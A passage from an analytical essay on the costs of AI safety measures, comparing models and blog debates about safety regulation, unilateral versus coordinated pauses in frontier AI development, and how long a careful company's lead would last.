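The 75% is an input to the model. Gan took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and treats it as the upper end of a range. With a starting risk of 25%, the same policy lowers the chance of catastrophe to 14%. In both cases, the policy cuts the total hazard $H$ by about 49%. The model is therefore evidence about how much a policy might reduce the danger, but not about how large the danger is.

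Even the reduction in risk depends on a judgement about how well safety research works. Gan set the rate of learning so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, and acknowledges that this choice makes safety research productive. Someone who thinks alignment researchers are making little progress on the dangers that matter should expect a much smaller benefit. The baseline also assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date and that the danger ends with the takeoff, for example because AI that is still under control can help align its successors.

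The model represents competition only by limiting the delay to any advance to 12 months, since a rival could overtake a company that slipped further. But the policy in the last row of the table starts with half of the computing in capabilities research and more than a third in safety, which cuts the share for customers from 45% to less than 17%. A company that did this alone would probably lose many customers to competitors, and the revenue that pays for its chips. The policy makes more sense as a rule for all leading companies than for one careful company acting alone.

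Whether to take computing for safety from capabilities research or from customers also depends on the starting shares. If capabilities research uses more than 64% of computing power, taking it from research sacrifices less, however much computing customers can use. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts, in which paying customers accounted for at most 27% of spending on computing in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more includes free users and internal use as well as research, so the share for capabilities research might be below 64%, but it could easily be above.

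### What proposed US safety rules would cost

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a much simpler estimate in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). It covers rules like those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These rules would require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

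Alexander puts the cost of testing at $25 million, somewhat more than the combined budgets of two nonprofits that do similar work. Training a model such as GPT-6 might cost $25 billion or more, so testing adds about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1%. He adds perhaps another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

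According to Alexander, America has about ten times as much computing power as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years. If safety rules added 2% to training costs, the advantage would fall to about 9.8 times. America would lose three to six days of its lead, assuming the lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio of computing power. Selling advanced chips to China could reduce the advantage to about two times. Alexander therefore thinks people worried about the race should focus far more on chip exports than on safety rules.

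The writer Rohit Krishnan replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (2025) that safety work slows a company's other teams, which have to wait for it and adapt to it, so the company tries fewer ideas each month. Facebook's legal department is about 2.5% of its staff, but Krishnan thinks it slows the business by far more than 2.5%. He also expects that talented young researchers will avoid companies with a lot of compliance work and that rules will expand once they exist.

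Alexander answered that he had already allowed for this friction by multiplying the cost of testing by ten. Krishnan accepted 1 to 2% as a reasonable estimate of the extra cost, but said that friction also limits a company's speed. A single 2% increase in the cost of a training run causes a small, fixed delay, but research that is 2% slower loses another week every year. Neither writer has measured the effect. The Facebook comparison includes the size of the department but not how much it slows the company, and Krishnan grants that the lawyers may prevent enough harm to be worth it.

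Alexander's estimate is plausible for the rules he had in mind, but it leaves out most of the alignment tax. It covers only what those rules would add to a training run. It doesn't include lower scores after safety training, harmless requests that a model refuses, or the computing power that monitors use every time a model runs. It also omits alignment research, which is the main cost in Gan's model. Companies already do some of this work voluntarily, so a law requiring it would add little to their costs, but a careless rival not subject to such a law could skip it.

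The proposals have also become more demanding. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help develop later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's forecast that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The forecast is very uncertain, but these delays are much longer than three to six days.

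### The dispute over stopping alone

In autumn 2026 the debate shifted from the burden of rules to whether a careful company should be in the race at all. Alexander's post *Against SURA* criticises a position he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", which holds that companies that take alignment seriously should stop building more capable AI even if their rivals continue, that their employees should quit, and that countries should restrict AI without waiting for others.

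Alexander's first choice is a pause that every company and government accepts. If that fails, he wants the most safety-minded companies to agree on a pause among themselves. Buterin (2026) describes this fallback, "Plan C", in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Under this plan, the careful companies race to extend their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they stop together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before the careless companies catch up.

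An agreement matters because careful companies may have a much longer lead over careless rivals than over each other. Suppose two careful companies are one month apart and the nearest careless rival is six months behind the second. The leader can pause alone for only a month before the other careful company catches up. If both pause, they have six months before the rival reaches the second of them.

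Alexander objects that stopping alone gives up the lead this plan needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a global pause is the best outcome and that many good futures may depend on this plan as a fallback. But he doubts that the two plans conflict as much as Alexander thinks. The fallback would fail if every careful company stopped for good, but a few resignations or a limited pause are much smaller steps. Mowshowitz expects reasonable steps of this kind to help both plans on balance, although he is unsure. He also thinks that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

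In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a more limited pause. He proposes that a leading company unilaterally stop its capabilities work, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else pauses. One company can do this more easily than a group, because it can define the pause to fit its own teams. Irving points out that a company that promised to pause only if others did would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped, though such a promise might seem easier to get.

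Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. He thinks it amounts in practice to openly racing for dominance, since in both cases people who believe they are the good side build dangerous AI first. Anyone who thinks they are right, including the rivals, can use that reasoning. Buterin prefers a principle that Alexander defended in the 2010s, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

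*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer. Alexander agrees that everyone should try to bargain first, and accepts that the careful companies might fail to arrange their pause. But he denies that the better side should surrender if bargaining fails. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting because war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

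Pace replies with analogies in which the better side's project is itself the danger, such as a safety company that starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more careful than a competitor's. Alexander's comparisons have a serious weakness here, because a misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous whoever built it, whereas Ukraine's weapons don't threaten Ukraine. Alexander's case therefore depends on the careful company having a substantially better chance of building a safe superintelligence.

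As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, which would prevent catastrophe. Without a pause, the risk is 40% if a careful company leads and 60% if a careless one does. If the careful company carries on, the total risk is 0.9 × 40% = 36%. If it stops for good, a careless company leads, and the total risk is lower only if the careful company's example raises the chance of a pause above 40%. For someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless in a race, and puts the two risks at 85% and 95%, the chance has to rise only to about 20%.

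Irving proposes a less demanding pause, in which the company resumes with a shorter lead if nobody follows. The shorter lead might raise the risk from 40% to 42%. The pause is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a global pause from 10% to just over 14%. With these invented numbers, a conditional pause is much easier to justify than a permanent one, though nobody knows how much either would influence other companies or governments.

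A global pause has its own difficulties. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, strongly favours having the option to pause. But new algorithms are harder for governments to monitor than large stocks of chips, and better algorithms make any hidden chips more useful. He also worries that an international regime could concentrate power or cede an advantage to authoritarian governments. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

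### How long a lead lasts

Plan C also depends on having a lead. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) sides with Alexander partly because expensive precautions require a lead and some market power. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

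Suppose a careful company has a six-month lead and its safety work slows its research by 10%. It then makes 0.9 months of progress each month, so the lead lasts

$$\frac{6}{1 - 0.9} = 60 \text{ months}$$

or five years. A single three-month pause uses up half of the lead at once, but if the company then returns to full speed, the remaining three months last indefinitely.

| Months from now | Lead with research 10% slower | Lead after a three-month pause | Lead with the pause, then 10% slower |
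|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 4.8 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 33 | 2.7 | 3 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 3 | 2.7 months behind |

For the first two and a half years, steady safety work leaves the company with a longer lead than the pause does, and after that with a shorter one. If the lead is only one month, steady safety work uses it up in ten months, while the pause puts the company two months behind straight away.

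The calculation assumes that the rival's speed stays the same. If copying the leader lets the rival work 10% faster, the gap closes by 0.2 months every month, and the six-month lead lasts 30 months instead of 60. In Jensen's model, a rival that sees the gap closing may also cut its own safety work to close the rest of it. If AI systems speed up their own development, a lead of the same number of months can mean a much larger gap in ability.

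A steady slowdown may also allow more safety research than a full pause for each month of lead given up. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a company that moves 19% of its research chips to safety loses only 10% of its speed (√0.81 = 0.9). Over 30 months, the company gives up three months of lead, and its safety researchers get as much computing as all its research chips provide in 5.7 months. A full three-month pause gives up the same lead but provides only three months' worth of computing.

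Irving, however, would allow a company to pause only its largest training runs and continue smaller experiments. This uses up less of the lead but also gains less time. Lifland reports a forecast that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A company that announces a three-month pause of this kind might therefore use up very little of its lead and delay dangerous capabilities very little.

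It is harder to decide when to pause fully. Under Plan C, the company would wait until the last moment, when AI systems are most useful as alignment researchers and it can study the dangerous system itself. In Gan's model, an early pause reduces risk more. If the company paused for three months at the start of the takeoff and moved all of its capabilities computing to safety, the risk would fall from 75% to about 55%. The same pause halfway through the gain in ability would lower it only to about 61%, because a quarter of the danger would already have passed. The 61% estimate leaves out the extra risk from existing models during the pause.

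The later pause would do as well only if safety research were at least one and a half times as productive by then. This is quite likely for training out failures that a benchmark can measure. It is much less certain for judging whether a superintelligent system is safe to release, which the companies would have to do in the last weeks of their lead.
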